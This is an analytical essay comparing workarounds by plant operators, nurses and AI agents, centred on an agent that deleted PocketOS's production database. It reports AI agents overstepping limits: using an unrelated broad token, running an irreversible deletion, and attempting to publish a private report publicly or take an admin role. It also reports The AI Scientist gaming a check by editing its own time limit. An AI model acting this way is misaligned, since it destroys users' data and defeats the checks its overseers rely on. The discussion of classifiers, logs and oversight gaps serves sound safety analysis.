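In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that its credentials did not match.

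The agent tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The company kept that token for managing web addresses, but it gave control over the whole account at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the production data in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The backups seemed to be gone too.

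When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model can write a plausible but inaccurate account of a past action. However, the explanation does fit the sequence of actions.

The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, and the command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. But deleting a database was a far worse case of what the rule was meant to prevent. The agent made this comparison itself when it explained its actions after the deletion.

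Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway, and argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the services it uses have to enforce the limits. Abdelwahab partly agrees in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but according to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed and Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. Both men had a commercial interest in who was blamed.

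Crane wrote his account before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered, while his customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed the following Monday that the data had been recovered.

### Blocking, asking, escalating and stopping

A block would have prevented the deletion. Anthropic's incident log contains a case that began in nearly the same way, when an agent met an authentication error and searched for other tokens. Auto mode has a rule against this, though PocketOS was using a different product. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. This works well when the rule is right, but if the rule does not fit the case, the agent still looks for an action that satisfies it, and nobody considers whether the rule should apply. The classifier allows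 some exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists, but these were also fixed in advance.

Asking could have brought in somebody who knew that the volume held live customer data. But a request to approve the deletion of a volume identified by a string of letters and numbers invites a yes or no. Asking why the credentials did not match, or what else used the volume, is more likely to draw out an explanation. The Brazilian supervisor asked the technician this kind of question. An agent can do the same, but only if it recognises that it is guessing.

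Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Operators choose that person based on what makes the case difficult. The reactor operator telephoned a technician who knew the instrument, then took the technician's suggestion to the supervisor, who had the authority to approve it. Auto mode escalates when the number of blocked actions reaches a threshold, so it does not escalate a single block that raises a serious question about the rule, but it may escalate a trivial one if the agent keeps trying. The decision then goes to the user, who may not know why Anthropic wrote the rule.

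Stopping is easier for most software agents than for a plant. The supervisor could stop the tests but not the heat coming from the fuel, whereas an agent that halts usually leaves things as they were. But a stop has to come before the damage, and nobody at PocketOS could have intervened in nine seconds. Railway already delayed deletions ordered from its website by 48 hours, and it has since done the same for deletions ordered through the route the agent used. The delay requires no judgement about rules and gives people time to find out what the agent misunderstood, but such a delay cannot recall confidential data that an agent has already sent elsewhere.

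Asking is the only one of these responses that can reveal what a rule is for, and only if the question is about the reason. The evidence is against giving the agent or the classifier a general freedom to work out a rule's purpose and set the rule aside when it does not fit. The classifier's second stage already reasons about what the user would have wanted, and many of its mistakes are cases where it found permission that was not there. Even licensed crews, who usually consulted a supervisor first, twice declined a safety system that they needed.

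An agent could more safely use a rule's purpose to extend the rule than to relax it. At PocketOS, the agent would have applied the ban on destructive git commands to databases too, and left any exception to a person. The only harm from a mistake would have been an unnecessary question. The same policy would suit a power station less well, because an action that looks cautious there, such as starting safety injection, can itself cut off the cooling.

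## Workarounds by operators, by users and by agents

An operator who meets an exception has to work out what should happen next, but one who uses a workaround usually knows already. Something is in the way, such as a sticking valve or a safety device that has tripped for no good reason. *Work-arounds, make-work, and kludges* (Koopman and Hoffman, 2003) defines a workaround as people using what they know to "create and execute an alternate path" when their path to a goal is blocked.

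### Errors, sabotage and permitted exceptions

Alter (2014) collected more than 300 articles that mention workarounds and, in *Theory of Workarounds*, listed four preconditions for one: an established way of working, a goal, something that a person sees as an obstacle, and the ability to think of a way round it and carry it out. Turning the wrong switch by mistake is an error rather than a workaround, because the operator did not choose to work differently.

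Sabotage has a different goal, since a saboteur wants the work to fail. Alter excludes attacks by outsiders but includes dishonest acts by people doing the job, such as doctors who record a more serious illness because it pays more. This breadth is useful for questions of safety, because a bypass that keeps a plant running can look the same from outside as one that lets somebody go home early.

Authorised exception handling is harder to separate from a workaround. Many IT support desks keep a database of known faults with an approved workaround for each, and Alter counts these as workarounds too. In the narrower sense used here, an alternative route becomes written work, and is no longer a workaround, once the organisation has written it down and decided who may use it. But people can use an authorised route for an unauthorised purpose. Suppose a hospital lets nurses override a barcode check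 when a patient's wristband is missing. A nurse who uses the override because scanning is slow is still working around the rules.

Alter's search found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but rejected. Such accounts would show how people choose among ways around an obstacle. The Brazilian control room provides something close to such an account, because cameras and recorders captured the crew discussing its options.

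### The key and the interlock

During a start-up test at the Brazilian plant, the procedure required a key on the control desk to stay locked in one position throughout. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the operators tried many times to lock the key, but it kept moving back. The supervisor concluded that the key had no mechanism to hold it in place, so an operator stood and held it for about half an hour.

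This workaround did what the procedure was meant to achieve and removed no protection. It took half an hour of an operator's time during a busy start-up. It also showed that something was wrong, but not whether the fault was in the key or the procedure. Designers sometimes make a key spring back on purpose, so that nobody can leave a temporary setting in place by accident. If they did so here, the procedure was wrong, and fitting a lock would have made the plant less safe.

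Operators faced a harder choice with the interlock set at 34 bar. Late in a shutdown, three circuits were removing heat from the reactor when a reactor pump stopped. Pressure in the primary circuit rose from 33 to 36 bar, and the interlock cut off one of the three. Because the shift was ending, operators from two crews discussed how to restore the circuit. They could bypass the interlock physically by opening a breaker, or lower the pressure with a water spray.

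The crew could restart the circuit by lowering the pressure, which satisfies the interlock's condition, or by opening the breaker, which disables the interlock and leaves the pressure unchanged. With the breaker open, the interlock could not respond if the pressure kept rising, so the crew would have to monitor it themselves. Carvalho and colleagues don't give the reason for the limit, but heat-removal pipework in reactors of this type is generally built for a much lower pressure than the primary circuit carries at full power.

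The reactor operator said that they had lowered the pressure "last time", and knew a trick for doing it manually. The foreman preferred this too, but the supervisor arriving for the next shift was unsure. As the foreman left, he joked about cheating "the big brother". Carvalho and colleagues report that the operators successfully bypassed the automation, but don't spell out the steps. The words "last time" suggest that the interlock had blocked a crew before, and that nobody had changed the limit or added guidance to the procedure after the trick worked.

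The same crews also worked around their alarms. When the instrumentation tests set off many nuisance alarms, the operators had no permitted way to suppress particular ones, so they switched off the buzzer inside an equipment cabinet.

Carvalho and colleagues argue that adaptations like these should not count as violations, even when they break a procedure, because operators need them in situations the designers did not anticipate. This is a good argument against blaming the operators, but it doesn't show that any particular workaround was safe. A more useful criterion for that, from the same paper, is how accurately the operators understand the plant's present state and what it will do next. Holding the key meets this criterion easily. Switching off the buzzer does much worse, because the crew could not tell the effects of the tests from a real fault, which would still have lit a tile or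 added a line to the alarm list, but without a sound.

### Barcodes on doorjambs

Three workarounds at one plant are too few to show how common workarounds are or how much harm they do. Hospitals provide better evidence, because nurses repeat the same task thousands of times. In many hospitals, before giving a drug, nurses scan a barcode on its package and another on the patient's wristband. A computer compares the barcodes with the prescription and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong.

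For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, helped one hospital analyse how the process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs from four hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Staff skipped steps, such as scanning the patient, or recorded a dose before the patient had swallowed it. Some attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, scanners or their own belt rings and scanned the copies instead.

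The causes of the workarounds included chewed wristbands, flat batteries and computer carts too large for the patients' rooms. Some drug barcodes would not scan because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

None of the workarounds was malicious, and some had an obvious benefit, such as getting an urgent drug to a patient without delay or letting a patient sleep. But a nurse who scans the copy on the doorjamb can pass the check and still give the drug to the wrong person. The check was also worth having, since over one later year the four hospitals recorded 23,828 mismatch warnings after which the nurse apparently changed course. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors each workaround could allow but did not measure how many it caused.

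A Dutch study came closer to measuring this. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, had observers accompany nurses in four hospitals for 5,793 medication administrations. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. Most errors were missed doses.

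Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) used the same data in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* to look for what led to the workarounds, which occurred in 63 per cent of administrations. The odds of a workaround were more than five times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, while the nurse's experience made no significant difference. Overwork could lead to both workarounds and errors, so the workarounds may not have caused all the additional errors. The result also suggests that reminding nurses of the rules would achieve little. Koppel and colleagues recommend making it easier to follow a policy than to work around it.

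### How a departure becomes normal

People often mean a workaround to be temporary and then keep it. Alter describes a factory where engineers installed a manual workaround while they solved early problems with a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never got the full benefit of the machine's precision. At an AT&T switching station that served New York's airports, staff had disabled battery alarms because of false warnings. The disabled alarms were one of several causes of a failure that grounded the flights of 85,000 passengers.

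The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how people stop noticing that they have departed from a standard. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The fault lay in the O-rings, rubber seals that were meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules, but she learned from the documents that NASA had a clear decision-making process and had followed it consistently.

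Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier shuttle flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why continuing to fly seemed reasonable each time. After a flight with damage, the next would have little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When the damage kept recurring, they took the regular pattern as a sign that the shuttle was performing as predicted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

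The erosion was an anomaly that NASA tolerated, not a workaround, but workarounds can become normal by the same reasoning. Each time a crew bypasses an interlock without harm, the method seems safer, even if it worked only because conditions were favourable. Earlier safe returns were poor evidence that Challenger could launch safely, because engineers had advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C) and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F (about 2°C).

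Official approval did not prevent this. NASA reviewed the risks before every launch, but the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for data and analysis, and so ratified the teams' conclusions. Staff also believed that by following all the rules they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. Vaughan's account starts from a disaster, so it leaves out the anomalies that NASA tolerated without harm. It gained some support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost after NASA had accepted damage from falling foam for years. But Vaughan was on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, so the board's agreement with her earlier findings is not independent confirmation.

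### Users who switch off the checks

Claude Code users met approval prompts many times a day, and many found a way round them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. If both percentages refer to all users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one.

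A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret, because it includes anyone who clicked the button for one harmless command, which is an ordinary use of it.

Anthropic provided all these options, so the users broke no rule. Whether they were working around the oversight depends on their reasons, as it does for a nurse who presses the override button. A user may not need prompts if the agent runs on a disposable computer that holds nothing valuable. But a user who allows every Python program because they are tired of approving the same test script gives up far more protection than they need to. The agent's later actions will then look properly authorised, much as a scan of the barcode on the doorjamb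 looks like a scan of the patient.

Anthropic published these figures while arguing for auto mode, and they don't include users' reasons for their choices. But they do show how a workaround can expose a design fault. The settings files were evidence that many people found the prompts not worth answering, even before Anthropic considered how rarely users refused one. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode follows the principle that Koppel and colleagues recommend by making the protected way of working nearly as convenient as the unprotected one. However, users who find the classifier irritating can still get round it by leaving auto mode, which immediately restores the broad rules that auto mode suspends.

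### Agents that find another route

Alter's 2014 list of questions for future theory included when software might be able to design and perform workarounds by itself. An example appeared ten years later in tests of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built that was meant to carry out research from the first idea to the written paper. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

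The Brazilian crew had faced a similar choice between lowering the pressure to meet the condition and opening the breaker to remove the constraint. The AI Scientist could have met its time limit by making the experiment faster, but it extended the limit instead. It is an old system by 2026 standards, so its behaviour doesn't show how often current agents do this. Extending the limit was also unusually easy, because the limit was in code that the system could edit.

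Anthropic describes a more recent case among its own staff. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where anyone could have read it. Claude Code's classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. Another agent was setting up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control, which the classifier also caught.

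Training that rewards finished tasks could be enough to make an agent try another route when the first one fails, even if it has no wish to break rules. Users generally want this persistence, since an agent that gave up at every failed upload would be of little use, and most detours are presumably harmless. Anthropic chose these examples because the classifier had stopped them, so they do not show how often agents take harmful detours or how many of those get past the classifier.

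Alter observes that workarounds are more likely to create new problems when the people who design them don't understand the reason for the existing process. Agents given only a short instruction are particularly prone to this. The reactor operator knew what the heat-removal circuit was for and what a crew had done on an earlier occasion, but an agent's instructions may not explain why a report belongs on one drive and not another. If the agent knows that the reason is privacy, it can look for a workaround that keeps the report private, such as saving it locally and telling the user that the upload failed.

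### Complaints, stories and logs

An operator who has to hold a key for half an hour has a good reason to complain, and the complaint may lead someone to correct the key or the procedure. By telling the story, the operator also warns colleagues who will run the same test. But an agent can work around a faulty drive in seconds without inconveniencing anybody. The user receives the finished report, and nobody learns that the drive is unreliable until there is no easy workaround.

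People don't always pass on what they know, either. The Brazilian operators kept their shortcuts out of formal discussions because they feared blame, and the trick for lowering the pressure came up only when somebody needed it. In the hospitals, staff often reported the workarounds and committees routinely discussed them, yet many persisted. A complaint helps only if it reaches someone with the time and authority to fix the fault.

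Agents have an advantage here because their software can record every step. Logs of blocked actions are the most convenient to review because there are fewer of them. At Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one blocked action. If many of these blocks involved the same rule and the same system, they might indicate an obstacle worth removing.

The hospital logs were useful but often too vague to identify the cause of a workaround. Nurses had to enter a reason whenever they overrode the barcode check, which they did for 10.3 per cent of drug administrations. Koppel and colleagues used these reasons to decide what to observe next. In one month the logs included 3,631 overrides for a missing or unreadable wristband, a problem that a hospital can fix. But for over three-quarters of the drug overrides, about 24,600, nurses recorded only that the barcode would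 not scan, which left unclear whether the barcode or the scanner was at fault.

The logs also missed most types of workaround, supplying evidence for only three of the 15. The researchers found the other 12 by watching, interviewing and attending meetings. When someone scans a copied barcode, for example, the log records a correct scan. Koppel and colleagues add that their study would have missed workarounds that hospitals had already adopted as "best practices".

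Logs of blocked agent actions have similar gaps. They omit detours that the classifier allowed, unchecked edits in the working folder, and everything done in sessions with the checks off. When an action is blocked, the log records the detour but not the fault that led to it. In the upload case, it would show the attempt to publish the report but not the problem with the internal drive. The session's full record should contain both, though Passi and Singh point out that users often cannot work out from such records why an agent relaxed a constraint.

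An agent could keep a more useful log by adding an entry whenever a step fails and it takes another route, stating what failed, what it did instead and whether it loosened any limit. Software could separately count failed steps and changes to permissions, so that the log would not depend entirely on the agent's own account. This would take less effort than having a busy operator write a report.

Someone would still have to read the log and be willing to act on it. After Challenger, NASA set up data systems to record all anomalies and track them over time. By 2003 everyone at the agency knew about the foam, but they had come to regard it as safe to fly with and kept flying despite the record of earlier strikes.

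## Keeping a shared picture of the plant

Logs help an organisation learn from a fault later, but a crew also needs to know what is happening now. No single member knows all of it. In the Brazilian plant, field operators had seen the equipment, the reactor operator knew the state of the primary circuit, and the supervisor knew who had permission to work on what. They combined this knowledge by talking, overhearing one another, walking over to look and asking again.

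Mutual awareness is knowing what colleagues are doing, how they are doing it and when it could affect one's own work. *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms* (Savchenko, Medema and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from a crew's shared understanding of the plant. The two are closely connected, because an operator often cannot interpret a reading without knowing what a colleague has just done.

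### Why the foreman kept walking over

The Brazilian foreman made the nearly 40 visits to the two main operators' workstations between 21:13 and 23:01, at the start of a shutdown. When something disrupted the work, the foreman stopped reading the procedure aloud and moved closer to the operators and their instruments. The count covers one crew on one evening, and Carvalho and colleagues do not report what the foreman learned on each visit. It is therefore better evidence of the foreman's effort to stay informed than of what that effort achieved.

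Written records could not replace the visits because staff were still filling in work permits and the shift-change register when the operators needed the information, especially about work out in the plant. Speech also let people qualify a record. When a colleague confirmed that the work on boiler 1 had finished, the foreman replied that the boiler was "theoretically" available. A permit cannot express that reservation because it is either open or closed. The permit was correct this time, although the scaffold had raised doubts about it.

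Keeping people informed takes operators' attention away from the plant. Between 21:00 and 23:00 the reactor operator answered 30 telephone calls. About half were from people asking about the state of the plant, such as whether the reactor had shut down yet, and another 40 per cent had nothing to do with operating the plant. Only about a tenth concerned something the operator needed. Carvalho and colleagues recommend distributing basic information about the reactor around the plant, which would presumably prevent many of the calls about the plant's state.

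People in the same room could interrupt each other with less disruption. When the foreman asked a question while the reactor operator was reading values from a recorder, the operator finished the readings and found the right page of the procedure before answering. The foreman could see why the answer was slow, whereas someone on the telephone cannot see that an operator is halfway through a checklist.

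### Following a colleague's work on the London Underground

Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, studied how staff manage crises in London Underground control rooms. On the Bakerloo line, a controller who managed the train service sat beside an assistant who informed passengers. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, which summarizes Heath and Luff's 1991 conference paper on the same research, describes how each followed the other's work without being told about it. They overheard each other's telephone calls and worked out what they themselves needed to do. When the controller revised the timetable, he muttered the numbers, which let the assistant know that the service was changing.

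Heath and Hindmarsh (2000), in *Configuring Action in Objects*, analyse a video recording from the same control room. A visitor was telling the controller a funny story when the assistant seemed to notice a problem at Waterloo station. The assistant switched a camera monitor to Waterloo, glanced at the controller and looked back at the screen. The controller looked too, but turned back to the story. At the next pause the assistant did the same. This time the controller ended the conversation, asked whether the train at Waterloo was number 33, and then changed the running times and numbers of several trains.

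A glance could convey this much because the equipment stayed in fixed places. Everyone knew what each screen was for and where each station appeared on the long diagram of the line, so they could tell roughly what a colleague was looking at. A glance also committed the assistant to very little, since it would not have interrupted the story or raised a false alarm if nothing had been wrong at Waterloo. People can therefore use a glance to share a suspicion that is too weak to report.

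The controller did not act on the assistant's first hint. Heath and Hindmarsh had to infer the assistant's intentions from the video, and they acknowledge that the assistant may not have known what the problem was. They chose this episode from a large collection of recordings, so it does not show how often such hints go unnoticed.

Informal speech can also mislead people. RSSB (2017), the British rail industry's safety body, describes a signaller who told a driver waiting at a level crossing, "You've got one to cross". The signaller meant one more train, but the driver understood one minute, drove across and was narrowly missed by the train. In another near miss, a track team and a signaller had not used a "repeat-back", in which the listener repeats a message to confirm it. Fixed wording and repeat-backs are safer for instructions, particularly between people who cannot see each other, while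 overhearing is more useful for information that nobody has thought to send. In ATSB's *Change to Railway Emergency Call and Train Emergency Call procedures*, a report to Australia's transport safety bureau, one person says that train controllers had listened in on emergency calls for more than 15 years and had often acted early because of what they heard. The bureau did not make this finding itself.

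### From wall panels to separate workstations

In an older nuclear control room, each part of the plant has its own panel, and operators have to walk to it. A supervisor who sees someone standing at the steam panel can guess which step of the procedure they have reached. In a digital control room, operators sit at separate workstations and can call up any part of the plant from their chairs, so a supervisor can tell much less from where they are. Heath and Luff had similarly warned that giving each person a separate display on the Underground would make glances less informative.

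Savchenko and colleagues, of Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, compared the two kinds of control room. They say digital displays are more flexible and show trends better, but they warn that the supervisor may become a passive observer and that the crew will need to talk more to make up for what they no longer see. They drew on published research and interviews with five experts, and took no new measurements of crews. The risk is plausible, but the comparison does not establish that digital crews know less about each other's work. Savchenko and colleagues add that a breakdown in communication does not by itself make a plant unsafe, because other crew members usually notice and correct it.

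They recommend training, briefings and peer checks, in which two people agree on an action before one of them carries it out. They also propose a "mimic screen" that would show the supervisor which procedure and step each operator was working on. The supervisor would regain much of the information they used to get from where people stood, and it would be more precise. But if an operator had reached the right step and was unsure about it, the supervisor would not know unless the operator said so.

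### What a handover carries

A handover can occur between shifts, two people, or two AI agents. A plant's incoming crew needs to know the state of the plant, which jobs are unfinished, which records or readings the outgoing crew doubts, and what to watch.

Carvalho and colleagues recorded two shift changes that show why these things matter. In one, the outgoing foreman said that staff had been changing a probe on boiler 1. When asked whether they had finished, the foreman said that the work was done and the boiler was being tested. Both statements may have been accurate, but nobody told the incoming crew whether they could use the boiler, and two hours later the panel operator was still trying to find out. The foreman could have helped by saying that the test was unfinished and who would confirm the result.

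At the other handover, two crews discussed how to get round the interlock on a cooling circuit. The outgoing foreman said the temperature was 69°C and thought it reasonable to expect 50°C by 11 a.m. The outgoing reactor operator objected that some time had passed and it wasn't getting any cooler. A log entry of 69°C would have been consistent with either view. The incoming crew heard the disagreement as well as the number because both crews were in the room together. Two shift changes at one plant cannot show how often handovers fail, but in both, a status report could easily have left out the most useful information.

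### What passes between a coordinating agent and its subagents

An AI agent also makes a handover when it gives part of its work to a subagent. The coordinating agent writes an instruction, and the subagent carries it out and returns the results. To the subagent, the instruction looks like a message from the user, so everything in it appears to have the user's permission.

For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode checks the task at delegation, when it is still clear that the coordinating agent chose it. The action classifier can stop the subagent from starting. Anthropic explains that without this check, the classifier monitoring the subagent might lack the context to determine whether the user ever wanted the task done. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a test database but mentions that the finance team may still need one table. If the coordinating agent passes on only the instruction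 to delete the database, the subagent has no reason to question it. The check at delegation is the best chance to notice that the instruction goes beyond what the user asked for.

The check on return exists because a harmless task can go wrong partway through if the subagent reads a web page or file containing a prompt injection. The check can only add a warning to the results, so the coordinating agent has to decide how seriously to take the warning.

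Both checks concern permission and security. Neither is designed to detect whether the instruction left out information the subagent needed, or whether the subagent was unsure of a result it reported as finished.

### Agents that do not ask what the others know

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether groups of agents can combine facts that only some of them have. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know the same seven facts, which make the wrong places look attractive, and each knows one more fact that the others do not. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. An agent needs both facts to rule out the bridge. The agents are not told that their information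 differs.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts from the start. Larger groups did worse than smaller ones. Li and colleagues found that the agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but that they tended to agree based on what everyone already knew, without asking what else the others might know.

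Part of this gap comes from how Li and colleagues built the test. They generated most of the tasks with an AI model and kept only those that it could usually solve with all the facts and seldom without them. But this selection did not determine how much discussion would help. They also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, a little over half of the way to the 60.4 per cent reached by people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, less than a third of the way to the 73.3 per cent it reached with all the facts. People are far from good at this either, and the models tested are now old.

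Estimates of how often agents withhold information vary widely. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts withholding at 0.8 per cent and failure to ask for clarification at 6.8 per cent. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), which uses the same list of failures, found withholding in 18.5 per cent of conversations between small models. Some of its tasks deliberately split information between agents, which gives them more to withhold. Training made the models less likely to ignore teammates or go ahead without clarification, but withholding stayed almost the same, at 18.7 per cent. Learning to respond better to teammates apparently does not teach a model to volunteer information they have not asked for.

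### Whether complete logs would be enough

Software could avoid some of these problems by giving every agent a complete log of what the others have done. The log would be up to date, unlike the permits in the Brazilian plant, and nobody could mishear it. In the test by Li and colleagues, single agents did well when they had all the facts, which supports this idea. For a short job, sharing everything is probably better than relying on agents to ask each other the right questions.

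However, the emergency task contains only eleven short facts, while the log of a long job may contain thousands of entries. Agents also do not always make good use of what they receive. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports 1,620 experiments in which agents actively exchanged information but consistently failed to combine it.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a related problem in debates where agents could read one another's answers. Of 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, 94.9 per cent included a failure to correct an earlier mistake. A debate that ends wrongly has almost by definition failed to correct something, so this figure is less striking than it looks. More informatively, agents who began in a correct minority lost the argument in 13.5 per cent of cases and won it in only 5.8 per cent. Increasing the number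 of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting them retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Most of the models were small, and the study did not cover agents that work together through shared files, as coding agents often do.

A log can also record every action and still omit doubts. If a subagent deletes a folder after finding two signs that it is obsolete and one that it is not, the list of commands shows only the search and the deletion. The doubt may appear in the agent's written reasoning, and in that respect an agent's full record can be more detailed than anything a control-room crew writes down. But auto mode's classifier does not see that reasoning, and a person may find the doubt only when reviewing the record after the folder has been deleted.

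A more direct solution is to include doubts in the handover. A subagent could return its result with a short note of what it assumed, what it left unfinished and what the next agent should check. Li and colleagues found that communicating in a simple, structured way substantially improved their groups' decisions. *AgentAsk* (2025) treats every message between agents as a possible point of failure and adds a step that allows for clarification before the work continues. Such questions take an agent some time and computation, but they do not break its concentration the way 30 telephone calls can break an operator's.

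Both methods work best when something in the message or the agent's reasoning shows that information is missing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent may invent details that are missing from an ambiguous message, and that small errors can grow as messages pass along a chain. An agent may not list an invented detail among its assumptions, and the next agent will then receive it as a fact.

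## How operating skill is kept and lost

Someone receiving a handover can spot an invented detail only if they know the system well enough to find the detail unlikely. The rest of the unwritten work depends on the same kind of knowledge. The Brazilian reactor operator, for example, noticed that a reading was stuck because they knew how it should change as the power rose.

### What operators know about their plant

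Psychologists call a person's understanding of how something works a mental model. Gary Klein and colleagues found this definition too narrow when they studied eight panel operators, who run petrochemical plants from a control room. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* divides a mental model into four parts: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds, and confusions. An operator's model of a pump might include what the pump does, its seal's tendency to leak after a cold start, how to keep running on the spare, and how easy it is to mistake a blocked filter for a failing pump.

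An engineer can describe how a pump should work before the plant opens, but people mostly learn how that particular pump fails, and what to do about it, by running it. Evidence from eight operators is enough to show that the old definition left something out, but not that operators with fuller mental models keep a plant safer.

Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it works. Operators who learn theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will not understand much of it, and they will forget it because nothing in their work brings it to mind. Even knowledge they did master becomes harder to recall if they seldom use it.

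### Fading skill, missing skill and losing track

Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Fine timing suffers most from disuse, and an expert who has only watched the automatic controls for years may control the process like a beginner. Bainbridge pointed out that this also makes diagnosis harder, because the operator cannot easily tell whether a fault or clumsy control is causing the swings.

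Newcomers may never acquire the skill. The first people to monitor automated plants had often run plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have, but had no data comparing the generations. If the concern is right, an automated plant's early safety record is misleading, because it partly reflects training that the plant no longer provides.

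Someone who only watches a plant may lose track of its present state. This problem is separate from losing skill, and it can affect an expert within a single shift. Automatic control can make it worse by compensating for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate.

"Deskilling" can describe all of these, but they need different remedies. Practice on a simulator might restore a faded skill, but operators would not learn the plant's current state from it.

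### Endoscopists without their AI

The most direct evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported how well doctors performed without such a tool after they had begun using it for other patients.

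*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design of a study at four Polish centres. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 without AI in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

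Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the study was not randomised, and the mix of patients or the season may have contributed. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies during the three months, so they can't have forgotten much. If the AI was responsible, it more likely changed how they looked at the screen. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a tool.

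A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

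| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for the mix of patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well once they gave up the AI as before they had it. They had not lost skill, but they had not kept the benefit of the AI either, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep it. The experienced doctors' results are a weaker test because the AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a modest loss, since their odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher.

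Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may be a temporary habit that disappears once people stop using the AI. This offers little reassurance about the oversight of automation, because people who oversee an automatic system usually keep using it.

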